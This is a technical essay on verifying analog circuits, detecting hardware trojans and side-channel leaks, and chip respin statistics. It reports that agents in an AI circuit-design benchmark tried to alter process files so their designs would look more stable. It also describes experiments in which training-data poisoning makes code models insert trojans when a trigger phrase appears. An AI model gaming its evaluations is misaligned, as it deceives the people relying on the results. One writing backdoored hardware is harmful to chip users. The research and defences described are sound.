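Differential equations describe how an analog circuit behaves. In one of the simplest, an input voltage u charges a capacitor C through a resistor R, and the output v follows

dv/dt = (u - v) / RC

If u jumps from 0 to 1.8 volts, v rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards 1.8 volts. A second circuit with an RC 1 percent larger may be just as good, but after the jump its output is up to 6.6 millivolts lower than the first circuit's. A miter would reject it, because a miter signals any difference at all.

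Allowing two outputs to differ by a fixed amount, such as 10 millivolts, is the wrong test for many circuits. Two oscillators running at 1.000 and 1.001 GHz may both meet their specification, yet after 500 nanoseconds one is high while the other is low. A checker would have to compare their frequencies instead.

Analog circuits can also amplify small differences. SAT sweeping works because merging two equal wires changes nothing later in the circuit. If a tool merged two analog wires that agree to within 5 millivolts, an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 could turn the error into 5 volts, or as much of that as its supply allows.

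Analog circuits are also harder to divide into parts, because connected parts affect each other. Two 10-kilohm resistors in series divide 1.8 volts down to 0.9 volts, but if the next block also draws current through 10 kilohms, the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. In an invited talk, Victor Konrad of the chip company Rambus gave this mutual influence as one reason why digital methods carry over so poorly to analog circuits.

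An analog specification is a list of limits. An amplifier might need a gain of at least 60 decibels (a factor of 1,000), less than 300 microvolts of noise, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Many amplifiers subtract part of their output from their input to keep the gain stable, but the returning signal arrives late. If the delay reaches half a cycle at a frequency where the loop still has a gain of 1, the feedback reinforces the signal and the amplifier oscillates. The phase margin is how far the delay at that frequency falls short of half a cycle, in degrees.

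The limits in an analog specification often conflict. For example, a change that improves the phase margin may reduce the speed. Jones, in *Analog and Mixed Signal Verification*, describes analog design as mainly an optimisation problem. Engineers set some parameters in the specification only after measuring the manufactured circuit, so a formal checker may not have a complete specification to work from.

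### Corners, random samples and one failure in a million

A circuit simulator such as SPICE solves the circuit's equations numerically for one set of conditions, so engineers repeat each simulation at the corners of the expected range. Covering every combination of five process corners, three supply voltages and three temperatures takes 45 runs.

The worst case may lie between the corners. A voltage reference, for example, often has its highest output in the middle of its temperature range. It could give 1.200 volts at both extremes and 1.204 volts in between, so testing only the extremes would miss a violation of a 1.203-volt limit.

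Corners normally shift all transistors of one type together, but neighbouring transistors also differ at random. Engineers use Monte Carlo simulation for this, which draws random values for each device and simulates the result, usually hundreds or thousands of times. If a fraction p of circuits fail, the chance of seeing no failure in N samples is

(1 - p)^N

If a circuit fails in one of every million samples, a run of 1,000 samples will show no failure 99.9 percent of the time. When N samples produce no failures, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which for 1,000 samples is 3,000 in a million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million samples without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one machine 5.7 years, and Jones notes that some simulations of a circuit's behaviour over time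 run for days or weeks. Even such a low rate matters because a chip may contain many copies of a block. If a chip has 10,000 copies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips will have a fault.

Engineers can do better by extrapolating. If an amplifier's error follows a bell curve and the limit is 4.75 standard deviations from the average, about one circuit in a million exceeds it. Estimating the average and the spread takes only 1,000 samples. This method assumes that the error still follows the bell curve far beyond the sampled values, and it doesn't predict different kinds of failure, such as an oscillator that doesn't start.

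### Formal methods for continuous circuits

Most analog circuits behave almost linearly for small signals around a fixed operating point, so a sweep over all frequencies describes their response to such signals completely. Jones argues that this ordinary analysis already counts as a formal method. In *A Formal Approach to Verification of Linear Analog Circuits with Parameter Tolerances*, Hedrich and Barke calculate with intervals instead of single numbers to prove that a linear circuit meets its specification for every combination of component values within their tolerances. But a linear analysis can't show that the circuit reaches the assumed operating point.

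One way to check a nonlinear circuit is to make its continuous states discrete. *Model Checking Algorithms for Analog Verification*, by Hartong, Hedrich and Barke, divides the range of possible voltages and currents into boxes and treats each box as a state, so that a property checker can search them. With 100 divisions per variable, four variables give 100 million boxes and five give 10 billion. *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization*, by Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues, puts the practical limit of such methods at about four variables.

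Reachability analysis avoids fixed boxes by starting with a set of states, calculating a shape that contains every state the circuit could be in a moment later, and repeating the calculation from that shape. If the shapes never touch a forbidden state, the circuit is safe. If one does, the cause may be a real fault, or the shape may include states the circuit can't reach. The method also works for hybrid systems, whose equations change when a switch opens or closes. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs*, a 2018 study, applied it to inverters, a NOR gate and an OR gate, which a digital tool treats as single symbols.

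Althoff and colleagues checked a larger function, a phase-locked loop (PLL), by simplifying it first. A PLL adjusts an oscillator until its output keeps step with a slower reference clock. Using a model with only five variables, they proved that a 27 GHz PLL always locks, and each run took less than a minute. The proof guarantees that the loop settles within 1,845 reference cycles from the largest starting errors. The slowest of 30 random simulations took 1,271 cycles, so a few samples can fall well short of the guaranteed limit, although part of the gap may be due to the oversized shapes used in the proof.

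However, Althoff and colleagues' model describes the blocks' behaviour rather than their transistors. Some voltages in the model can reach 10 volts because it omits the limits of the circuits that drive them. Althoff and colleagues concede that methods for linking such a model to the transistors are only "semi-formal".

That link is a form of equivalence checking within a tolerance. Steinhorst and Hedrich (2012), in *Equivalence checking of nonlinear analog circuits for hierarchical AMS system verification*, generate inputs that drive both versions through all their reachable states, then compare their outputs in an ordinary simulator. Coşkun, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Equivalence Checking of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using Gradient Ascent*, search for a large difference between the versions by following the direction in which the difference grows fastest. This search is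 good at finding mismatches, but it can stop at a local peak, so finding no large difference doesn't prove that none exists.

### An oscillator that sometimes does not start

In 2008, researchers at Rambus challenged the formal verification community with a circuit of only 16 transistors. Four forward inverters form a ring with four nodes. Four more inverters connect the nodes on opposite sides of the ring, pushing the two nodes in each pair towards different values. When the two groups of inverters are about equally strong, the circuit oscillates.

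If the forward inverters are much stronger than the connecting inverters, the nodes can lock at alternating high and low voltages. If the connecting inverters are much stronger, each pair acts as a memory cell and holds its value. At some sizes in between, whether the circuit oscillates depends on the voltages at power-up. *Formal Identification of DC Operating Points in Integrated Circuits* (Mitchell, 2012) reports that a real design passed the usual analog validation, but the problem appeared only on manufactured test chips. Simulation can easily miss it because the oscillation is stable once it has begun.

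Yan and Greenstreet (2012), in *Oscillator Verification with Probability One*, first proved that no physical oscillator can start from every state. The possible starting voltages form a solid block. As time passes, the circuit's equations can stretch and bend this block but can't tear a hole in it, whereas the states close to a repeating cycle form a ring with a hole in the middle. Some starting states must therefore never reach the cycle. In this circuit, for example, identical inverters with equal voltages on opposite nodes drift to a balance point and stay there. The best possible result is that such states have probability zero, and Yan and Greenstreet proved this in three steps:

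1. They divided the four-dimensional space of voltages into boxes and repeatedly discarded boxes that the circuit can leave but never enter. After they had refined the grid to 64 divisions per variable, only 0.45 percent of the space remained, and in it the opposite nodes behave almost as mirror images.
2. Near the balance point, they showed that two states that differ in certain directions move apart exponentially, so at most one of them can stay there. The states that get stuck therefore have no volume, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none.
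3. They treated each pair of nodes as one signal, which left two dimensions, and used reachability analysis to show that all remaining states lead to the same cycle.

The whole proof took about 20 minutes. Applying reachability analysis directly in four dimensions would have taken at least 450 days.

The oscillator starts when the connecting inverters are between about 0.67 and 2.0 times the size of the forward ones. An AI tool that sizes this circuit could use that range as a hard limit. For ratios between 2.0 and 2.25, the result is inconclusive because the reachability step fails, even though a separate analysis finds no stable locked state.

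The proof has some gaps. The second step tested values of s at intervals of 0.01 or less, but not the values in between. The transistor equations are fitted to simulator data with errors of up to 1 percent. The proof also assumes that all inverters in a group are identical, so it leaves out the random variation that Monte Carlo simulation is meant to cover.

A simpler check looks only for stable steady states, in which the oscillator could lock. Interval arithmetic can rule out a whole box of voltages at once if the current into some node is positive throughout the box, because that node's voltage must then be changing. In a slide presentation, Mitchell reports results for plain rings of up to 25 inverters but admits to no longer being able to reproduce any of them. Akhter, Reiher and Greenstreet later released an open-source tool and, in *Finding All DC Operating Points Using Interval Arithmetic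 Based Verification Algorithms*, reported what they believe is the first fully automatic check of the Rambus start-up problem. But ruling out steady states doesn't exclude a wrong or chaotic oscillation. Seoul National University's *GCHECK* (2013) also checks for those, but it uses simulation, so it can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

### Analog circuits designed by AI

AI systems now choose analog circuits' topologies (which components connect to which) and the sizes of their transistors. Most work in a loop with a simulator. In *AaLLM* (2026), one language model proposes component values, a second criticises them and a third decides between the two. This system needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer simulations than similar ones. *AnalogAgent* (2026) reuses lessons from earlier tasks, and on one hard task it found a correct circuit in 17 seconds, compared with about seven minutes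 for an older system. But a fast answer is of little use if the test is weak, and *AnalogSAGE* (2025) reports that researchers often validate such systems on idealised transistors instead of a factory's own models.

*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, is the most demanding test so far. It has 50 tasks from 17 chip designers, based on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Agents get two hours and a simulator, and a separate program then runs hidden tests of the published specification. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 combinations of model and settings, passing 78 percent of its attempts, while the worst passed 8 percent. Fable solved 45 tasks at least once but only 32 in all three attempts. Almost all the failed designs were legal circuits that missed an electrical limit.

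Tight limits also make it easy to spoil a good design. One agent had a passing circuit three hours into a longer trial, kept editing, and submitted a version with 318 microvolts of noise, over the limit of 300. The agent had no access to the results showing that its earlier version had passed.

During development, some agents tried to change the temperature coefficients in the process files, which would have made their circuits look more stable than they were. The researchers now protect the files and pass only the circuit to the judging program. A simulator can also be wrong without tampering, because its transistor models hold only within certain limits. One agent specified output transistors 4 micrometres wide and repeated each 10,000 times, for a total width of 4 centimetres each. The simulator failed to find an operating point, so the design was rejected, but another simulator might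 have returned a believable number.

The task with the most checks, a digital-to-analog converter, has 2,083, which is more thorough than most tests of AI-written code. Those checks cover 11 combinations of process, voltage and temperature but only eight cases of random variation. If those eight cases were random samples, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Of the 50 tasks, 35 allow some ideal resistors, capacitors or inductors, and area usually doesn't count. Zhang and colleagues say that a pass does not make a circuit ready to manufacture.

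The benchmark also stops before layout and has no measurements from real chips. Layout strongly affects analog circuits because every wire adds capacitance. A layout can pass its layout-versus-schematic check and still add enough capacitance to use up an amplifier's phase margin.

### Digital logic connected to a simplified model

Simulating a whole chip transistor by transistor is too slow, so engineers replace each analog block with a short program. A real-number model, for instance, represents a voltage as a number and recalculates it only when something changes. *Mixed Signal Design & Verification for Complex SoCs* (O'Sullivan and O'Riordan, 2021) describes how such models shortened simulations of a large chip at Renesas. Whether the digital logic passes then depends on how the model behaves, and the model may be wrong.

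A real-valued model of a stable circuit can be unstable. *Practical Considerations for Real Valued Modeling of High Performance Analog Systems* describes this for a feedback amplifier with a gain of 1,000. Suppose the amplifier subtracts half its output from a 0.5-volt input, multiplies the result by 1,000, and can output between 0 and 1.8 volts. The real circuit settles at 0.998 volts. The model starts at 0, calculates 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 volts, and limits this to 1.8. It then calculates 1,000 × (0.5 - 0.9) = -400 volts and limits this to 0, so it keeps alternating between 0 and 1.8 volts. This happens because the model leaves out the time a real amplifier's output takes to change.

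The opposite error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate it. A model that only doubles its input can never oscillate, even if the transistor circuit does. If a model of the Rambus oscillator produced a clock from the first moment, no digital test would reveal the start-up failure.

Many errors at the analog-digital boundary are ordinary. Kundert and Chang (2005) wrote in *Verification of Complex Analog Integrated Circuits* that even a simple analog block can have hundreds or thousands of control bits, and that functional bugs were increasingly the cause of catastrophic failures. Suppose a receiver has eight gain settings, and the model treats setting 7 as the highest while the circuit treats it as the lowest. When a signal is too strong, the digital controller will turn the gain up instead of down, but a formal proof of the controller against the model will still pass.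 This is a particular risk if one AI agent wrote both the controller and the model.

In *Analogous Alignments* (2024), a team included an analog model in a property checker's setup and found several bugs early. The model extends the proof to how the digital and analog parts work together, but only as far as the model is accurate. Jones lists phase-locked loops whose oscillator never starts, loops that lock to the wrong frequency and loops that hover around the right one. Most of these failures can occur even after engineers have verified every component separately, so the combination needs its own check. Simulation has missed each kind of failure on practical designs.

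## Malicious circuits and information leaks

Unlike the accidental faults described so far, a hardware trojan is a deliberate change to a circuit. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a trojan into a trigger, the rare condition that switches it on, and a payload, the effect it then has. A payload may change the circuit's function, leak information, disable the circuit or degrade its performance. A circuit without a trojan can also leak secrets when its timing or power use depends on the data it handles. Checks that only compare outputs can miss both trojans and these leaks.

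### Where a trojan can enter

An attacker who tampers with a language model's training data can make the model write trojans into RTL. A supplier can hide one in a third-party block, and a compromised design tool can insert one during synthesis or layout. After the design is sent to the factory, anyone who handles the layout file or the masks can alter it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to the files is enough, because normal production would carry the change to the chip.

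Where a trojan enters the design flow largely determines which checks can help detect it. An equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist can expose a trojan that the synthesis tool added, but not one that was already in the RTL.

### What tests and proofs can find

Suppose a trojan switches on when a 64-bit input has one particular value. The chance that 10^12 random tests include that value is about

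10^12 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-8

or 5 in 100 million. An engineer might think to test an adder's longest carry, but nobody has a reason to test a value that an attacker picked arbitrarily.

An equivalence checker's solver finds the trigger value and returns it in the counterexample, so no one has to guess it. This works only if the reference is clean. Without a trusted reference, comparing designs from several separately trained models, as NoTB does, could expose a trojan that only one model produced. The comparison would fail if all the models had been trained on the same poisoned data.

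The check also covers only the inputs and outputs it compares. A trojan can hide behind a debug address excluded from the check, or in behaviour the reference does not specify. It can also copy data into an extra register without changing any output. A tool that pairs registers may list the extra one as unmatched, and engineers should then find out why it is there.

A proved property excludes only the trojans that would break it, so an incomplete set of properties, such as the first three for the queue in an earlier section, can miss a trojan. Bounded proofs also miss any trigger that takes more clock cycles than the tool examined, which *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) calls a fundamental limitation.

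Another approach is to search for logic that the tests never use, since a trojan stays inactive until its trigger occurs. Ordinary designs also contain rarely used logic, such as error handling, so this search raises false alarms, and it can also miss trojans. VeriTrust introduced a method of this kind in 2013, and a year later DeTrust described trojans designed to defeat such methods.

Some formal methods need neither a reference design nor a specification of the trojan. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) compares two copies of the same accelerator. In a non-interfering accelerator, earlier jobs do not affect later ones, so two copies with different histories should handle the same job identically. A trojan triggered by a certain sequence of jobs would make the copies behave differently. A trojan triggered by a single input would affect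 both copies equally, so this comparison alone would not reveal it.

### Poisoned models that write hardware

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on three open models of about 7 billion parameters each. They added a small share of malicious examples to the training data so that a harmless-looking phrase in a request would make the model include a trojan. Without the phrase, the models wrote normal code. The attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time on average. The trojans left the modules' outputs unchanged, so the code still passed its testbenches and would also have passed an equivalence check on those outputs.

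Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect a poisoned model. In one *RTL-Breaker* (2024) experiment, a poisoned model scored 95 percent as high as the clean version on VerilogEval, and the benchmark did not detect the malicious logic.

Yang and colleagues' defence works while the model is writing code. A small second model reduces the request to its functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter", and drops remarks about style or quality. The main model then predicts each next piece of code twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. If the predictions differ sharply, the method gives more weight to the one from the reduced request. This cut the attacks' success rate to 2.2 percent on one benchmark and 1.4 percent on another, with almost no loss of code quality.

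The defence relies on attackers putting the phrase in the part of the request that doesn't affect function. Yang and colleagues give good reasons why this is easier for attackers, but they accept that some may adapt. The defence also requires control over how the model chooses its output, which customers of a hosted model often lack.

### Language models as trojan detectors

Xiao and colleagues built a dataset of more than 17,000 trojaned designs by using GPT-4.1 to add trojans to about 4,000 clean ones. They removed telltale comments and signal names, then tested detectors on 4,407 modules. GPT-4o, given only the code and a question, classified 94 percent of the modules correctly. The best versions of their method, which trains a classifier on the internal representations of a model specialised in RTL, reached 98 to 99 percent.

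About 80 percent of the modules contained a trojan, so a program that flagged every module would score 80 percent. TrojanSAINT, an older tool that analyses netlists, scored exactly that on the designs it could process.

The high share of trojaned modules also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be on a real chip. One of the best versions found 99 percent of the trojans, and 99 percent of the modules it flagged had one. With about 3,530 trojaned and 880 clean modules, that is roughly 35 false alarms, or 4 percent of the clean modules. At that rate, on a chip with 1,000 modules and one trojan, the detector would flag about 40 clean modules along with the trojaned one.

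Engineers could review 41 modules, especially since the detector also ranks suspicious lines and usually puts the trojan's lines in the top 3 to 5 percent. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans, so the detector may do worse on trojans written by a human attacker or another model. It can help engineers decide what to review first, but a module it doesn't flag may still contain a trojan.

### Correct processors that disclose secrets

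An instruction set defines what each instruction does but usually not how long it takes. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a divider that takes 32 cycles, or only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. Every result is correct, so the processor conforms to its instruction set. But if a program divides by a secret number, anyone who can time the program learns whether the secret is one of those two values.

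Speculative execution causes subtler leaks. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition it hasn't yet computed, it guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded instructions may already have brought data into the cache, a small fast memory, which makes later accesses to that data quicker. If a secret determined which data they fetched, the difference in timing reveals something about the secret. The Spectre attacks exploit this. The registers and main memory still end up as the instruction set requires, so even a complete proof of conformance would not reveal the leak.

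A small optimisation can create such a leak. In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018), Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues changed 17 of the roughly 250,000 lines in RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design. The change bypassed a buffer in the cache, which removed a delay between certain loads. The processor became faster, still worked correctly and passed all the tests supplied with the RISC-V framework, but a program could now work out protected data from timing. An AI agent rewarded for speed and correct results could easily make the same change and have it accepted.

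Power use also leaks information. An 8-bit register that changes from 00000000 to 11111111 switches eight bits, while a change to 00000001 switches only one and uses less energy, so someone who measures the supply current closely can learn about the data. A model made of ones and zeros does not include current, but engineers can add an approximation of it. Reineke describes work that used this approach to verify Ibex, a small RISC-V core, against power leaks, with a mapping that the researchers had to define by hand.

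### Proving that a secret has no effect

Information-flow tracking marks each signal that may depend on a secret. The marks spread through the gates, and a property checker tries to prove that none reaches a public output. Simple versions mark too many signals. If s is secret, the output of s XOR s is always 0 and reveals nothing, but it still gets marked because the inputs are marked. Some flows are also necessary. The output of an encryption circuit has to depend on the key, so engineers must exempt that flow, and a trojan could then leak the key through the same output.

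Fadiheh and colleagues add that earlier formal versions check selected paths, so somebody has to suspect the right path first. Their own method, unique program execution checking (UPEC), avoids this by comparing a design with itself:

1. The tool makes two copies of the chip's logic, with equal register contents. Only the protected data in memory differs.
2. The solver may choose any program and almost any starting state.
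3. It tries to make the registers that a program can see differ between the copies, in any clock cycle.

If it can't, no user program can obtain the secret by any route. A delay of one cycle counts as a difference, so the proof covers timing. The method assumes that the system software never loads the secret unsafely and that the cache works correctly. Engineers have to establish both separately.

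On the modified RocketChip, UPEC found the first sign of a leak in one minute and the full leak in three. Proving the original design secure took 35 minutes when the secret was not in the cache. With the secret in the cache, the main run took three hours and the engineers needed ten working days, because the secret reached 23 internal registers and they had to show that it could go no further. The tool also found an ordinary bug that let privileged software move the start of a supposedly locked memory region.

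*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) extends the method to whole microcontrollers. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) applies it to BOOM, a larger processor that AI agents later redesigned as BLOOM. The paper proves that the timing of BOOM's basic arithmetic and multiplication does not depend on the data, but finds that the timing of its branches, divisions and square roots does.

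### Contracts between hardware and software

A processor in which nothing affects timing would be very slow, so designers need a way to state which leaks they allow. A leakage contract does this for each instruction. For the divider above, it could say that a division reveals whether its divisor is 0 or 1. Let C be everything that the contract says a run reveals and A everything that an attacker can observe. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and s′ that differ only in what software can see, such as registers and memory,

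C(s) = C(s′) implies A(s) = A(s′)

The example processor would violate a contract under which a division reveals only the number being divided. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 would look the same under that contract, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32. Under the correct contract, programmers know that they must not divide by a secret that could be 0 or 1.

Checking this directly requires four machines: two copies of the processor, and two simple ones that run the same program one instruction at a time to compute C. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, removed the simple machines by reading the same information from the processors as they complete each instruction. This assumes that engineers have already verified that the processor computes correctly. The team tested a contract for programs that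 never load secrets into registers when run without speculation:

| Processor | Lines of Verilog | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sodor, runs instructions in order | 2,700 | Proved secure |
| SimpleOoO, out of order, with a defence | 1,000 | Proved secure in 2.5 hours |
| SimpleOoO without the defence | 1,000 | Leak found in 2 seconds |
| Ridecore, out of order | 8,100 | Leak found |
| BOOM, out of order | 136,000 | Leak found in 2 hours |

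The four-machine method could not prove either secure design within seven days. With the faster method, the search ran for 24 hours without an answer after Tan and colleagues excluded the leaks they had already found in BOOM. Its proof time grows exponentially with the number of instructions that can be in progress at once. SimpleOoO normally has room for four, while realistic out-of-order processors have room for more than 100.

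*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove correctness and the absence of timing leaks together. A proof of correctness alone can miss a leak when the specification leaves choices open. For example, an instruction set may let a processor choose when to respond to an interrupt, a signal to pause its current work and handle an event. A processor that responded at once only if a secret bit was 1 would follow the specification and reveal the bit. *Granite* therefore requires every such choice to depend only on public information. The proof covers a pipelined processor with branch prediction and interrupts, and is combined with a proof about an encryption program. However, the processor has a minimal instruction set and runs a single thread, and the proof does not cover power or timing differences within a clock cycle.

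Reineke concludes that verifying complex commercial processors will require better algorithms. These processors' designs are also secret, so outside researchers test the finished chips instead. They run a program on two inputs that should look the same under a contract and measure whether the chip behaves differently. A tool called Revizor has exposed several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. Such tests can find leaks but can't prove there are none.

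### Inspecting the finished chip

No check of the RTL, netlist or layout can detect a change that somebody makes afterwards. Designers can try to leave little room for such a change. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams hardened 7-nanometre layouts while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

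Engineers can also photograph the chip and compare it with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ground and etched away the back of four chips and imaged the logic cells with an electron microscope. One team had introduced ten differences between each chip and its design file, and another used image-matching software to look for them.

| Process | Logic and filler cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
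|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

This is a very good result for 3.4 million cells. Even at 28 nanometres, the software wrongly flagged only about one cell in 4,000, and people can check 360 images by hand. But each imaged area was only one to two square millimetres, so a large processor would take far longer.

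Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a better matching method, which found all 40 changes. They also discovered that the random changes had made the test too easy. In the 28-nanometre cell library, five pairs of cells have different functions but look identical in the images. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the inverse of the other's output. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one such pair each. An attacker who knew this would choose those pairs. Design teams can tell their synthesis and layout tools to avoid these cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to increase area and reduce speed only slightly.

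Inspection destroys the chip, so customers never receive the chips that engineers examined. If an attacker changes a mask, every chip made with it has the same change, so inspecting one chip may be enough to find it. If an attacker swaps 1 percent of the finished chips for altered ones, a sample of ten will contain no altered chips about 90 percent of the time.

Some changes are also hard to see under any microscope. An attacker can alter how a transistor behaves by changing the impurities in its silicon without changing its shape. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes such changes as detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in practice, especially in large modern designs.

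## Faulty chips despite formal verification

Most new chips need at least one respin. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was ready for production. The figure was 32 percent in 2020. Formal verification became more common over roughly the same period, but the trend is weak evidence against accepting AI-written designs on the basis of a proof, because the survey counts respins of every kind and doesn't match them to what each team had proved. Intel's accounts of individual bugs are more useful.

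### Sixteen successes in 320

Wilson Research Group carries out the survey every two years, and Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the results. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the newest edition, reports 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGAs. The success rate covers only the first group. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020) and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* give the figures for 2020 and 2022.

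| Edition | Participants | Recruited from | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | Industry lists | 32% |
| 2022 | 980 | Industry lists | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | A sample provider | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 604 | A sample provider | 5% |

The drop between 2022 and 2024 is hard to interpret because Siemens changed how it finds survey participants. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing exact figures across that change. Siemens' accounts of the change are also inconsistent, since its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes a sample drawn from industry lists.

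The drop from 2024 to 2026 doesn't have this problem, and it is probably too large to be chance. If all 320 chip engineers answered the question, 5 percent is 16 projects, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators. Part of the drop may therefore reflect harder projects. Siemens does not claim to know the cause.

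### Why chips need respins

Logic and functional flaws are the most common cause of respins. In 2022, analog faults came second, followed by power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). *Part 12* of a series on that year's survey (Siemens, 2022) traces the functional flaws mainly to design errors, but also to specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. A respin can have several causes. In 2020, analog tuning contributed to 41 percent of respins, safety features to 11 percent and security features to 10 percent.

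Logic flaws do not explain the whole decline, and a proof about a chip's logic cannot prevent yield problems or voltage drop. In the 2018 edition, Siemens found that functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012, and attributed the fall in first-silicon success to other faults, such as slow or fast signal paths, voltage drop and mixed-signal problems. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports a similar pattern for 2024, when logic flaws were stable or falling while yield, reliability, safety and security problems rose.

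Some respins are also planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Synopsys executive says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A company that expects to make a second version may send the first to the factory earlier, with more bugs in it.

The survey also found that 35 percent of chip projects used formal property checking in 2022. Siemens (2022), in *Part 9*, reports that use had grown 4.2 percent a year since 2012 and was much higher on designs of more than 10 million gates. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* reports growth of about 5.8 percent a year for the 2024 edition.

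These figures can't show whether property checking works. In 2022, 35 percent of projects used it and 24 percent succeeded with first silicon. Those percentages are possible whether all the successful projects used property checking or none did. In the first case, 69 percent of the projects that used it succeeded and all the others failed. In the second, 37 percent of the projects that didn't use it succeeded and all the others failed.

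Clarke reports that projects using formal and other advanced methods had fewer respins in 2024. This may not be due to the methods, because companies that can afford formal specialists may also be better at the rest of chip development. But these companies also tend to use formal methods on their largest designs, which could make the methods look less effective than they are.

Even a perfect comparison of projects would not show whether the proofs worked. Suppose a team proves its floating-point unit correct, then needs a respin because the clock generator sometimes doesn't start. In the survey, this would count as a failed project that used formal verification, although the proof was sound and the unit works. A fair test needs a list of the bugs in formally verified blocks and a description of what engineers had proved about each block.

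### The Pentium division bug

The most famous processor bug was in the new divider of Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, which could have benefited from a formal proof. The divider produces two bits of the quotient at each step. It looks up the next digit, from -2 to 2, in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. If the digit is slightly too large, the next step can compensate with a negative digit. But if the table gives 0 where the digit must be 2, the remainder becomes too large for later steps to correct.

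For *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) read the Pentium's division lookup table from the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Eleven of them had no effect, but the other five gave wrong results in about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10 percent chance of exposing the bug.

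Intel found the Pentium's division flaw in tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design. That October, a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, Intel offered replacements to everyone. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the processors.

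According to Intel, a script left out some entries when it transferred the table to the circuit. Shirriff thinks the table was already wrong, because the missing entries match a mistake in the formula for the table's upper boundary. An equivalence check between the table and the circuit would have caught the bug if Intel is right. If Shirriff is right, that check would have passed, and only a check against the definition of division would have caught it.

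Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gives a third explanation, in which engineers shrank the table shortly before release and relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff gives good reasons to doubt this. In Colwell's account, the engineers started from the table in the older 486 processor, but the 486 didn't have one. None of the three explanations mentions a machine-checked proof, so the bug isn't evidence that one failed.

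The original designers had filled the table's unused entries with 0. Intel's fix put 2 in all of them, instead of correcting only the missing entries. This removed any chance of reading a wrong 0 there and made the circuit about a third smaller, because large uniform areas of the table need less logic.

The division bug also changed how Intel worked. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in instructions that control the processor, could not be changed after the chip was made. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small microcode corrections at start-up. Intel had added this feature for debugging, but after the division bug it realized that the feature could also repair chips already sold. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both at Intel, say that the company has focused on formal verification of arithmetic since the bug.

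### Proof in place of testing on the Core i7

Intel made formal verification the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction (the small steps that make up ordinary instructions). *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the project, which took about 20 person-years.

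The team used symbolic simulation, which gives the inputs names such as a and b instead of values and calculates a formula for each output. One run then covers every value of those inputs. The team compared these formulas with a specification of each microinstruction. They also needed an invariant for the control logic, which grew to about 800 parts, largely because the design switches off so many clocks to save power.

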